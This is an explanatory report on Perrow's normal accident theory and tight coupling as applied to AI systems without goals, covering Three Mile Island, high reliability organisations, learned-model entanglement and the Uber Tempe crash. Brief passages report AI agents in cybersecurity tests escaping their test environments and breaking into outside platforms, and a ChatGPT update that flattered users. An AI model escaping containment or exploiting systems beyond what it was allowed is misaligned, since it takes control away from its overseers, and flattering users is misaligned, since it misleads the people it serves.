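# Normal accidents, tight coupling and correlated failure in AI systems without goals

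## What an accident without an agent is, and what counts as catastrophic

On 6 May 2010 an American investment firm used a computer program to sell a large block of futures, contracts whose value follows the price of shares. The firm had set the program to sell at a pace based on how much others were trading, regardless of price, so it kept selling as the market fell. The market fell and mostly recovered in less than an hour, an episode traders call the Flash Crash.

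An agentless accident is unintended harm from an automated system that people can explain by the system's design, connections and use, without attributing aims to it. The theory that best fits such accidents is normal accident theory, which the American sociologist Charles Perrow published in 1984, prompted by the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Perrow writes in the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* that nothing people design, build and run can be perfect, and that occasionally two or more small failures interact in a way no designer anticipated. Where the parts also depend closely on one another, trouble can spread before the operators understand it. Perrow's examples were nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical works, and later candidates included global financial markets and software failures. Trading programs, scoring models and language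 models now do routine work in banks, hospitals and government offices, and it is an open question whether the worst accident involving them would be on the scale of an air crash or much larger.

### Models and deployments

Many of these systems contain a model, a program that turns inputs into outputs using numbers called weights. A credit-scoring model, for example, estimates an applicant's chance of default from their financial history, and a language model takes in text and produces more text. A computer sets the weights during training by running the model on many examples, scoring the outputs and adjusting the weights to improve the score.

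A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that companies reuse as the base of many different products. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, defines it as a model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). A bill in the Illinois General Assembly has since used the same three conditions.

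A non-agentic deployment is an AI system in use that maps inputs to outputs or follows a fixed procedure, and whose behaviour people can explain without attributing goals or plans to it. The definition covers deployments because the same model can be used agentically or non-agentically. A language model is non-agentic when one company uses it to sort letters into ten categories, but not when another company gives it a payment card and tells it to organise a conference.

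SB 53's definition of an AI model includes inferring outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives", but this need not mean that every AI system has a goal of its own. The objective may be a lender's aim of reducing defaults, or it may be the formula that scored the outputs during training. Neither implies that the system in use chooses its own means to an end.

### A test for agentlessness

An accident is agentless if an investigator can fully explain the harm by inputs, rules, connections and human decisions. Inputs are the data that reached the system. Rules turn those data into outputs, whether programmers wrote them or training produced them. Connections carry the outputs to other machines and to people. Human decisions include those about the system's design, purchase, settings and supervision. If the explanation is incomplete without saying what the system was trying to do, the accident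 was not agentless.

For this test, a full explanation must also predict what would have happened if circumstances had differed a little. Without that requirement, every computer program would pass, because a computer only does arithmetic on its inputs. An explanation made of trillions of multiplications would not help anyone foresee the next accident. If someone blocks the third step of a fixed procedure, the procedure stops or passes an error along. If someone blocks the third step of an agent's plan, the agent may find another way to the same result, and nobody can predict which way without knowing what result it was after.

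A credit-scoring model can cause an accident without having a goal. Suppose a credit bureau changes how it records missed payments, and a lender's model, trained on the old records, then turns down thousands of sound applicants. This happens because the input changed while the weights stayed the same, the lender automatically refused everyone below a cut-off, and no one was checking. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) discusses a real scoring model that American health-care providers used to pick out high-risk patients for extra care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs even though no component had failed. The developers had explicitly worried about bias but did not foresee that their choice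 of proxy would cause it.

The trading program of 2010 also passes the test, because its selling rule, the market data and the other traders' reactions are enough to predict its behaviour. When people say that such a program "wants to get out of its position", they are describing what the firm wants. A program that learns by trial and error which orders make money is a harder case, because "it does whatever has tended to pay" may predict its behaviour better than any list of rules.

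An ordinary program can also call a language model in a fixed sequence. The first call summarises a customer's complaint, the second assigns it to a department and the third drafts a reply. The model cannot add or skip a step. Suppose the summary drops the word "not" and the company cancels the wrong policy. Investigators can trace the error from call to call, but they may never learn why the model dropped the word, because nobody can yet read most of what the weights encode. This gap in the explanation is not evidence that the system had an aim, because the unexplained part is still part of the rule. This deployment therefore passes the test, though less clearly than the credit model.

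When a language-model agent is given a task, it chooses which tools to use and decides each next step from the results. Harm it does usually doesn't count as an accident without an agent, because explaining the harm normally requires mentioning the task. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, describes dozens of incidents in which AI agents undergoing cybersecurity tests got out of their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. These 2026 break-ins don't count as agentless, because the agents' steps make no sense without the tasks they were pursuing. Still, agents can have a part in an agentless accident. If ten thousand agents all query the same weather service at nine o'clock and it collapses, the timing of the queries explains the collapse, whatever the agents' tasks were.

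None of this settles whether any of these systems has a mind. Assuming that a chess program is trying to win makes its moves much easier to predict, but hardly anyone thinks it has experiences. Someone could also believe that language models have something like beliefs and still agree that the complaint-handling accident had no agent, because those beliefs don't help explain it.

Kroll and colleagues would probably disagree with where the test draws the line between accidents with and without an agent. They reject questions about risk "from AI" because they think risk arises from interactions between the parts of particular real systems, including the people, incentives and institutions around a model. On that view, an accident involving an agent is also largely a matter of management. This view has considerable merit, which is why human decisions are one of the test's four ingredients. But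 the distinction is useful in practice, because engineers who remove the bad connection after an agentless accident can expect it to stay removed, whereas if an agent was involved they also have to consider what it will try next.

### Accident, misuse and policy

An accident is harm that nobody intended. If a fraudster uses a language model to write convincing letters to pensioners, the harm is intended, so this is misuse, however simple the software. California's legislators made a similar distinction in the opening findings of SB 53, where they attribute catastrophic risk to both "malicious uses and malfunctions". But "malfunctions" is too narrow a term to cover all accidents. The health-care model, for example, did just what its developers had built it to do.

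Harm can also be policy. If a government decides to cut a benefit and has a computer apply the new formula, the people who lose money have been harmed by a choice, not an accident. Cases are harder to classify when the people in charge knew of a danger and did nothing. Kroll and colleagues argue that the hazards behind famous disasters were usually well known beforehand, and that organisations failed to act on them. Ignoring a known risk is negligence, but the resulting harm is still an accident. But if officials know that the harm is happening and keep the system running anyway, they have accepted it. Harm that began as an accident can therefore become policy when an automated scheme runs for years.

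### How much harm is catastrophic

*Accidents, Normal* sets a fairly low threshold for catastrophic potential: a system has it if it is capable of "killing hundreds with one blow", or of contaminating large amounts of land and the living things on it. Perrow wanted the threshold for deciding which systems societies should abandon, sharply scale back or redesign, so it applies to what a system could do. Three Mile Island counts because the reactor came close to a large release of radioactivity.

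The threshold in SB 53 is lower still. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Drafters lowered the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50, according to California State Assembly analyses of an earlier version and the later text. New York and Illinois now have virtually identical definitions, in laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's client note *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

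For agentless accidents, the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths matters less than its condition on how the harm happens. The incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Suppose that a language model in a fixed hospital procedure garbles medication notes and 60 patients die. The accident passes the threshold but seems to fall outside the definition, because the model has not evaded anyone's control and a clerk who garbled the same notes would be careless but would not have committed murder. The law also covers only frontier models, so a credit model or a trading program would not qualify. It excludes harm that a frontier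 model causes in combination with other software unless the model materially contributed, which could be hard to establish in an accident of interacting parts.

Much of the duty to report incidents also depends on actual injury. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, but state officials thought the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The governor's recommendations of November 2026 would widen incident reporting, but they are not yet law.

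The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, sets no minimum number of victims for either a "serious incident" or "systemic risk" in the version published in 2024. One death is enough for a serious incident, and so is serious harm to one person's health or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Systemic risk applies to the most capable general-purpose models and depends on a model's reach and its effects on society. The EU amended the Act in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a June press release, describes the changes as simplifications that keep the main provisions and the risk-based approach. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, says the law takes full effect in 2028.

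Scholars of global catastrophic risk set the threshold several orders of magnitude higher. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) say that a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, such as a major earthquake, would not qualify as a global catastrophe, while one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, such as an influenza pandemic, would. They deliberately leave the range in between vague. They rate a risk by its probability, its scope (how many people it affects) and its intensity (how badly it affects them). A chemical leak that kills everyone in one district has the highest possible intensity for those people but only local scope.

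The 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, shows how much these measures differ. *Accidents, Normal* estimates that it killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. Even the low estimate is ten times what Perrow's threshold seems to require and eighty times California's figure, but the high estimate only matches Bostrom and Cirkovic's example of a disaster too small to count. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, each exceeded California's figure and came close to Perrow's "hundreds", but were far smaller than Bostrom and Cirkovic's example.

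Serious scale means harm to many people, up to hundreds of deaths or billions of dollars, from which the affected society recovers. Catastrophic scale means thousands of deaths or more from one accident, or a comparable lasting loss of an essential service, and "global catastrophe" is reserved for millions of deaths. By these definitions Bhopal was catastrophic and the 737 MAX crashes were serious, and an event that California's law calls catastrophic may be only serious. These thresholds are useful because, if 50 or a few hundred deaths counted as a catastrophe, the 737 MAX would already show that automation without goals can cause one, while if the threshold were ten million, hardly any industrial accident in history would help answer the question. The boundary between hundreds and thousands is rough, and an accident with 900 deaths would not differ meaningfully from one with 1,100.

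This report sets no financial threshold for catastrophe, because financial losses are a poor guide to lasting harm. The Flash Crash erased about a trillion dollars of share value, a tenth of the Bostrom and Cirkovic figure, but most of it was back before the market closed. A payment system failure is a nuisance, or at worst serious, if it lasts an afternoon, but it is catastrophic if it lasts for months and shops cannot buy food, regardless of the financial loss.

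## Interactive complexity and tight coupling in Perrow's theory

Perrow sorts accidents by how they happen, regardless of how much harm they do. A component failure accident happens when one part fails, or when several parts fail in a sequence the designers foresaw. A system accident, or normal accident, happens when several failures interact in a way the designers did not foresee and the operators could not understand in time. In *Normal accidents*, Perrow (1999) calls these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they rarely happen. Perrow's case for the theory and some criticisms of it both rely on Three Mile Island.

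### Three Mile Island

The reactor in Unit 2 at Three Mile Island had two circuits of water. Pumps drove water in the primary circuit through the core, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. This water then flowed through the steam generators, where it heated the water in the secondary circuit to make steam that turned the turbine. If the secondary circuit stopped carrying heat away, temperature and pressure in the primary circuit would rise.

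This began to happen on 28 March 1979. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow attributes the accident to four failures, three of which had happened before. Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, an article from 1981, gives the details:

1. A faulty valve let water into the polisher, the equipment that cleans the water of the secondary circuit. The pumps feeding the steam generators stopped.
2. Backup pumps should have replaced the lost water, but two valves in their pipes were shut. Workers had closed them for a routine test and had not reopened them. This was the most blatant human error of the day, though reportedly not an important one.
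3. A relief valve opened to let excess pressure out of the primary circuit, as it should have, and then stuck open.
4. An indicator in the control room showed the relief valve as closed. The indicator was a recent addition, and it registered only whether a signal had gone to the valve, not the valve's actual position.

The reactor shut down automatically eight seconds after the first pump stopped, according to *Three Mile Island and Bhopal*, a chapter published by the US National Academies. The shutdown ended the chain reaction, but the core still gave off about as much heat as a 55-megawatt reactor and needed water to stay cool. Water escaped through the open relief valve for about two hours.

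Emergency pumps began injecting water automatically. The operators now saw contradictory readings of low pressure in the core and a pressuriser, the tank that regulates pressure in the primary circuit, that seemed to be filling up. A completely full pressuriser can cause serious damage, and the operators had learned to prevent this. No instrument directly measured the water level in the core, and steam was distorting the readings they did have, which suggested that water covered the core. So the operators cut the injection to about half, which left the core with too little water.

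The operators discounted or failed to pursue other signs that the reactor was losing water. The relief valve had been leaking for weeks, so they could learn little from readings on its drain pipe. According to *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, about 32 minutes in, instruments showed water leaving the core at more than 700°F, the top of their range, and the operators assumed the instruments were wrong. Six minutes later they switched off pumps that had been clearing water from the reactor building for almost half an hour, without asking where the water was coming from. So many alarms were sounding that they had to turn some off.

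Someone who arrived about two hours into the accident worked out what was wrong. Without that person, Perrow writes in *Accidents, Normal*, the whole core could have melted and breached the containment building. More than half the core did melt, although in 1981 Perrow still thought it had only been damaged. He concluded, "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in the 2019 blog essay *High reliability organizations*). The operators could easily have handled any of the four failures alone, but together the failures misled them, and their training then led them to make things worse.

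### The two dimensions

Perrow generalised from this case to two properties of systems. Interactive complexity, the opposite of linearity, is the degree to which parts can affect one another in unfamiliar, unplanned or invisible ways. Tight coupling is a lack of time, buffers or substitutes between parts, so that a problem in one part spreads to the next before anyone can act. *Accidents, Normal* lists the signs of each property, lightly reworded here.

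| Complex systems | Linear systems |
|---|---|
| Parts close together | Parts spread out |
| Common-mode connections | Dedicated connections |
| Interconnected subsystems | Separate subsystems |
| Few possible substitutions | Easy substitutions |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Multiple controls that interact | Separate controls with one purpose each |
| Indirect information | Direct information |
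| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding |

| Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|
| Delays impossible | Delays possible |
| Fixed sequence of steps | Changeable order |
| Only one method | Alternative methods |
| Little slack in supplies, equipment and staff | Slack possible |
| Buffers and backups only where designers put them | Buffers and backups that happen to be available |
| Few substitutes, all planned in advance | Substitutes that happen to be available |

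In a common-mode connection, one part serves several others. If a single pipe cools two machines, a blockage stops both. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which parts that people assumed were independent fail together because they share a cause. In a feedback loop, the output of one step returns to an earlier one, as when a chemical plant uses waste heat from a late stage to warm an early one. Information is indirect when operators have to infer the state of the equipment from something else, as they did with the relief valve.

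Slack is spare time, capacity, money or staff that lets a system absorb a failure. Three Mile Island had little slack. Its steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in other manufacturers' designs. The plant's design let the reactor keep running when the turbine stopped, which was a commercial advantage.

The two properties are independent in Perrow's scheme, so they divide systems into four groups. A dam is linear and tightly coupled. When it fails, engineers may have no way to stop it, but they understand what is happening, so it is a component failure accident however many people it kills. An assembly line is linear and loosely coupled. A fault in the middle doesn't interact in surprising ways with a fault near the end, and someone can halt the line. A university is complex and loosely coupled. Departments, courses and people affect one another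 in many unplanned ways, but the university can replace an absent teacher and delay or retract a bad decision. Government agencies with several goals, such as welfare offices, are in the same group.

Perrow expects system accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants, chemical plants and aircraft. A system can leave this group by becoming more linear or less tightly coupled. Most systems become more linear over time, as aircraft engines did when jets replaced pistons. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once controllers could assign aircraft to separate narrow lanes.

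### The argument for inevitability

Perrow's argument has three premises.

1. Nothing is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and the environment can all fail.
2. In an interactively complex system, some failures will interact in ways nobody foresaw, defeat the safeguards and mystify the operators.
3. In a tightly coupled system, the effects will spread before anyone can work out what is happening.

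It follows that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however well people run it.

The number of possible combinations makes the second premise plausible. One operator testified that the plant had one or two thousand valves, and that staff would sometimes expect to find one or two in the wrong position. A thousand valves can form almost 500,000 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, but nobody can test them all. Training in 1981 covered accidents that the designers had anticipated, which generally had a single main cause.

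An accident can be both inevitable and rare. If each reactor had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a system accident in any year, a hundred reactors running independently for thirty years would have about a 95% chance of at least one.

The premises don't imply that one-in-a-thousand figure, though, or any other, and they don't imply how bad the accident will be. In 1981 Perrow extrapolated from experience instead. American nuclear power had already had at least sixteen other serious accidents or near accidents, and Perrow expected about sixteen more in the next 400 reactor-years. Perrow also mentioned the possibility of 100,000 immediate deaths and gave the country "another five or ten years of grace". The ten years ended in 1991 without such a disaster. This doesn't refute the theory, because a low enough rate is compatible with any number of years without a disaster, but it means "inevitable"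 has little practical meaning until someone estimates the rate.

### Central or local control

Perrow thought that better management could not fully solve the problem, because tight coupling and complexity require opposite kinds of organisation. In a tightly coupled system, events move fast in a fixed order and only the people at the top can see the whole system, so staff need to carry out central orders immediately. In a complex system, small failures interact in ways that no order covers. Only the operators near the equipment can make sense of these failures, so they need the freedom to investigate and improvise.

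*Accidents, Normal* describes it as difficult, and perhaps impossible, for a system to be centralised and decentralised at once. Perrow found that risky systems mostly erred towards centralisation, which designers and managers tend to prefer. The only clear solution was a major redesign, which reduces efficiency. Canada's reactors are reportedly more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. The American design came from the navy's smaller, safer reactors, and the power industry scaled it up to save money.

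Aircraft carriers seem to escape the dilemma. They have a strict chain of command, yet Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini found that even the lowest-ranking seaman can abort a landing. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) doubt that this generalises. They point out that the seaman can make only one decision, which is to return to a safe state, and that the sky around a carrier is usually almost empty. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

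Local control is therefore enough when one simple action is safe regardless of what is happening elsewhere. The dilemma remains for systems with no such action, such as a nuclear reactor, whose core still needs cooling after shutdown.

### Organisations that rarely fail

La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley asked why some hazardous organisations have so few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a Californian nuclear plant, among others. Roberts proposed counting the times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not, and calling it a high reliability organisation if the count was in the tens of thousands.

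Karl Weick and colleagues later identified five habits of such organisations. These organisations worry constantly about failure, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from errors, and defer to whoever knows most, regardless of rank. They also duplicate important jobs. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops landing aircraft. If such habits are enough to prevent system accidents, Perrow's conclusion is false.

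Leveson and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that these habits are enough. The researchers who described the habits studied only organisations selected for their good records, which cannot show that the habits caused the records. The organisations were also not very complex or tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it matters, and a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert flights. La Porte and Consolini wrote that these organisations had "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side of their work, which operators of a complex system lack.

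The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is a more impressive success. It covers only the integrity of submarine hulls and the systems for controlling and recovering from flooding, and Leveson and colleagues report no loss from a hull problem in its first 45 years. But a navy has no competitors or shareholders pressing it to cut costs. Under pressure during the Cold War, the Navy removed safety-critical work from the overhaul of the USS *Scorpion*. Kroll and colleagues describe the *Scorpion* as the only submarine under the programme to be lost in an accident.

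The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using declassified archives on American nuclear weapons. He chose a case that should have favoured high reliability theory, because preventing an accidental war was a top political priority, the armed forces could isolate and drill their staff, and no accidental detonation or war had ever occurred. For each incident, he checked whether the factors each theory named were present and whether they had affected safety.

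The archives contained close calls, several from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard in Minnesota shot at what seemed to be an intruder climbing a fence but was actually a bear. This set off the wrong alarm at an air base in Wisconsin, where pilots ran to their aircraft believing that war might have begun, and an official drove onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, staff at a radar station detected a satellite near Cuba just as someone inserted a test tape simulating a Soviet attack. The station reported the attack as real, and the mistake became clear only when no explosion followed.

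Both cases fit Perrow's pattern, because harmless events combined in a way nobody had planned for. Sagan concluded that luck and individual common sense had often prevented disaster, and that high reliability theory explained the record less well than Perrow's theory did. He also added two organisational causes to Perrow's theory. People in large organisations can't process all the information they need, and groups within them protect their own interests, so the organisations often fail to learn from accidents.

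This is good evidence against the idea that discipline and a strong safety culture can prevent unforeseen interactions. It is weaker evidence that one of the incidents would eventually have led to war. Leveson and colleagues observe that the same near misses could show either how lucky the United States was or how robust its defences were, and it is hard to tell which from a record with no actual accident. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, describes the debate's core arguments as "remarkably stable over the years", a sign of unresolved issues.

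### Reliable parts in unsafe systems

Leveson and colleagues also charge both camps with confusing reliability and safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it is free from unacceptable losses. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander even though every part was reliable in this sense. The lander's legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, which was expected. The software treated these signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. The designers had not considered how the legs and the software would interact.

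Perrow counts a failure as an accident only if it damages part of the system and disrupts its output. Leveson and colleagues note that, oddly, a failure that killed hundreds of people but left the system undamaged would not be an accident by this definition.

A defender of Perrow could answer that he lists design among the things that can fail, and that the lander's design failed. But that brings the case within the theory only by broadening "failure" to cover almost anything that goes wrong. It seems better to keep Perrow's account of unforeseen interactions and drop the requirement that a part must fail. Kroll and colleagues already read Perrow this way, citing his 1984 book for the claim that correctly working components can cause a system to fail. The change matters for software because software doesn't wear out and often does exactly what someone specified.

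The distinction also weakens the case for inevitability. Perrow argued that safety devices can add complexity, and Leveson and colleagues agree that backups can. But engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, separate parts that don't need to interact, or shape connectors so that nobody can plug them in wrongly. These measures often make a system simpler. On this view, the risk of an accident depends on a system's particular design and shouldn't be attributed to a whole industry. Perrow also recommended redesigning some systems, but Leveson and colleagues are much more optimistic about how often redesign will work.

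### Vague dimensions and few accidents

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, argues in *The limits of normal accident theory*, among other objections, that the theory's concepts are badly defined and that it covers only a very small category of accidents. In a later paper, *Issues in safety science*, he concludes that the theory "fails to explain any real accident".

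The charge of vagueness is largely fair. Perrow's lists describe what an investigator should look for, but not how to measure it or how many of the listed features make a system complex. Leveson and colleagues add that Perrow gave entire industries a single position on the chart, although designs within an industry vary widely. He put spacecraft on the tightly coupled side, for instance, but their engineers use conservative, loosely coupled designs. Perrow admitted in a footnote that the positions might be partly circular. His rough idea of how often an industry had system accidents may have influenced where he put it, in which case the chart can't be used to predict those accidents.

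Leveson and colleagues also compare the chart with accident rates. Commercial aviation is in the dangerous group but has remarkably few accidents, while mining and oil refining, which Perrow rated as less complex or less tightly coupled, have many. This is weaker evidence against Perrow's theory than it seems, because his prediction concerns only accidents in which failures interact, and a mine can have a terrible record made up entirely of component failures. A fair test would measure the complexity and coupling of individual plants without looking at their accident records, and then compare plants with the same hazards.

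Wolf and Berniker tested Perrow's classification in the petroleum industry in 1999, and Wolf continued the work with a study of petrochemical plants and refineries. They defined complexity and coupling in ways that researchers can measure. Perrow reports in *Accidents, Normal* that the 1999 study "supports and even extends" the theory. That is encouraging, but Perrow is assessing his own theory, and the results come from a single industry.

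Perrow largely concedes that the theory covers few accidents. *Accidents, Normal* classes Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* shuttle explosion and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as avoidable accidents caused by large mistakes. Some chemical, aircraft and marine accidents qualify as system accidents, and people died in them, but Perrow did not consider them catastrophic. This makes the theory less useful for predicting catastrophes, because by Perrow's classification the worst industrial accidents up to 2001 came from ordinary mistakes in dangerous places rather than from unforeseen interactions, which had produced close calls and smaller disasters.

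### Warnings and hindsight

Kroll and colleagues argue that organisations usually knew of the hazards behind famous disasters but failed to act because of commercial incentives, constant rush and cultures that discourage bad news. If they are right, unforeseeable interactions explain few of these disasters. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, changed the assumptions in its risk model after its own stress test showed that rising interest rates would hurt its bonds. It collapsed about two and a half years later.

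Perrow agrees about many such cases, and blames production pressure for many component failure accidents. The disagreement is over whether any accidents remain once those cases are removed. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, argues that even Perrow's main example was a management failure, and the evidence for this is strong. In September 1977 the same kind of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators there also cut the water injection. Luckily, the plant was running at only about 9% of capacity, and they found the open valve before the core was damaged.

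A Babcock & Wilcox engineer who investigated wrote a memo urging the company to warn every plant with such equipment. Departments passed the memo among themselves until after the accident at Three Mile Island. An engineer at another utility had described almost the same sequence of events in a report, which reached the regulator in November 1977 and the manufacturer five months later. An article from the American Nuclear Society argues that correcting either of two small omissions in the original design would have prevented the accident.

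Perrow replies that such warnings stand out only after an accident. Utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and nobody could have acted on all of them. Investigators also rarely study plants where the same conditions existed without an accident, so they can't tell how often a supposed warning is followed by one. This is not a very convincing defence of the manufacturer, because the Davis-Besse memo concerned a real event, identified the operators' error and proposed a cheap remedy.

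But it is less clear that the remedy would have worked. The memo stalled partly because some of the company's experts feared that its advice would make the pressuriser fill up, the danger operators were trying to avoid. After Three Mile Island, the company sent the new instructions to all the plants concerned. Several months later, another plant followed them with dangerous results, and the instructions went back to something closer to the old ones. Operators had to decide whether to cut the injection before they could know which kind of accident they were in.

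## Whether learned components make software more complex

The staff at Three Mile Island had a thousand or more valves to track, but they could look up what each one was for. A neural network, a model that passes its inputs through many layers of simple calculations, can have billions of weights, and few of them have a purpose that an engineer could state. A trained network may therefore raise a program's interactive complexity, the degree to which its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can see. Or the complexity may already have been in the task, and training only moves it from the code into the weights and the data.

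### How training could add hidden connections

Programmers usually work from a specification, a written statement of what the program should do. If a late fee applies after 30 days, a tester can check days 29, 30 and 31. Companies mostly train networks for tasks where nobody can write such a statement, such as telling a pedestrian from a cyclist. Testers have only labelled examples to check against, and a good score on those is weak evidence about inputs that don't resemble them. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes image classifiers that fail when someone alters a single pixel. Software with a specification can also fail, as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander showed, but investigators can compare its behaviour with the specification.

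Training also mixes inputs together. In hand-written code, the rules about an applicant's age and income can sit in separate functions, and a programmer can change one without touching the other. Training a network adjusts the weights for all the inputs at once, so if a lender removes one of fifty inputs and retrains, the effect of the other forty-nine can change too. Engineers call this entanglement, and the slogan "changing anything changes everything" was in use by 2015.

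In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so much that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the flattery in combination. The results of its automated tests and a trial with users had been good, although some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off.

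Models with nearly the same test score can also behave differently in use, a problem called underspecification. Many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, and chance partly determines which of them training produces. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues showed this by training models several times, changing only the random numbers used. The copies scored almost the same on ordinary tests but differed on harder ones, such as eye photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. Retraining a model can therefore change how it handles unusual cases even if its score stays the same.

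A hand-written program often stops or prints an error when its input makes no sense, whereas a neural network usually returns output in the normal format whatever the input. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, give the example of machine translation. Early translation programs worked in separate steps, such as labelling parts of speech, replacing words and adding endings, and each step had checks that flagged obvious faults. A single network now does the whole job without those checks. One such system translated "Good morning" as "Attack them", which led to an innocent man's arrest.

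Plausible outputs can also hide faults in the surrounding code. In August and September 2025, three overlapping bugs in the software that ran Anthropic's Claude models made some of their answers worse. The company reported that the bugs caused different symptoms on different hardware, so users' complaints pointed to no single cause. Its tests did not detect the decline, partly because the models often recovered from isolated mistakes. Of these examples, this is the closest to Perrow's pattern, because several faults coincided while test results looked normal.

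### A better fraud model and a worse credit model

Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants: 100 fraudsters, 900 honest people with short credit histories and 9,000 honest people with long ones. A fraud model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100, and a credit model uses that score as an input. The fraud model is bad at telling false identities from short histories, so it scores both the fraudsters and the people with short histories at about 80, and everyone else at about 20.

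20% of the people with short histories would fail to repay, compared with 3% of those with long ones. A high fraud score is therefore a good predictor of default, and training gives it a large weight in the credit model. The credit model rejects the 1,000 people with high scores and accepts the other 9,000, of whom 270 default.

The fraud team then retrains its model on better data. Fraudsters prefer to impersonate people with long histories, so the new model scores fraudsters at 90, honest people with long histories at 20 and honest people with short histories at 5. It is much better at detecting fraud. But the credit model now accepts the 900 people with short histories, and the lender loses money on them as a group. Another 180 loans go bad, and the default rate rises from 3% to about 4.5%. Nobody knew that the credit model had depended on the fraud model's mistake, because the dependence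 was never a design choice.

*Fixes That Fail* (2021) explains why retraining the credit model may not fix the problem. One reason is approximation error, which arises when a model is too simple to fit the new pattern. Suppose the credit model can only apply a single cut-off to the fraud score. The old scores put everyone it should refuse on the same side of the cut-off. The new scores put fraudsters at the top and risky borrowers at the bottom, so it can refuse one group but not both. A more flexible model could refuse both, but it may need more training examples than the lender has, which leads to estimation error.

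Hand-written rules could cause the same trouble if a credit team relied on an overcautious fraud rule. But someone would have had to write that reliance into the code, where a colleague could find it. The lender could also have caught the problem by testing the two models together on the records that trained the credit model. It would have needed to keep those records, because after refusing everyone with a short history, it would have no recent repayments from such applicants to test on.

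### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

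| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
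| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the rules that made the changing labels matter. Whenever an object's label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. It treated an unknown object as stationary, and it generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to travel along that lane. The sensors had tracked a woman crossing the road for about four seconds before the software predicted that she would be even partly in the car's way.

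At 1.5 seconds before impact the software planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. Avoiding her required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, which the software classed as an emergency. In an emergency it held back its planned braking for one second, while it rechecked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the delay began. When it ended, the hardest braking the software was allowed to use could not prevent the collision, and its rules did not allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe. The software sounded a warning and began to slow the car gradually, and the car hit her at about 39 mph.

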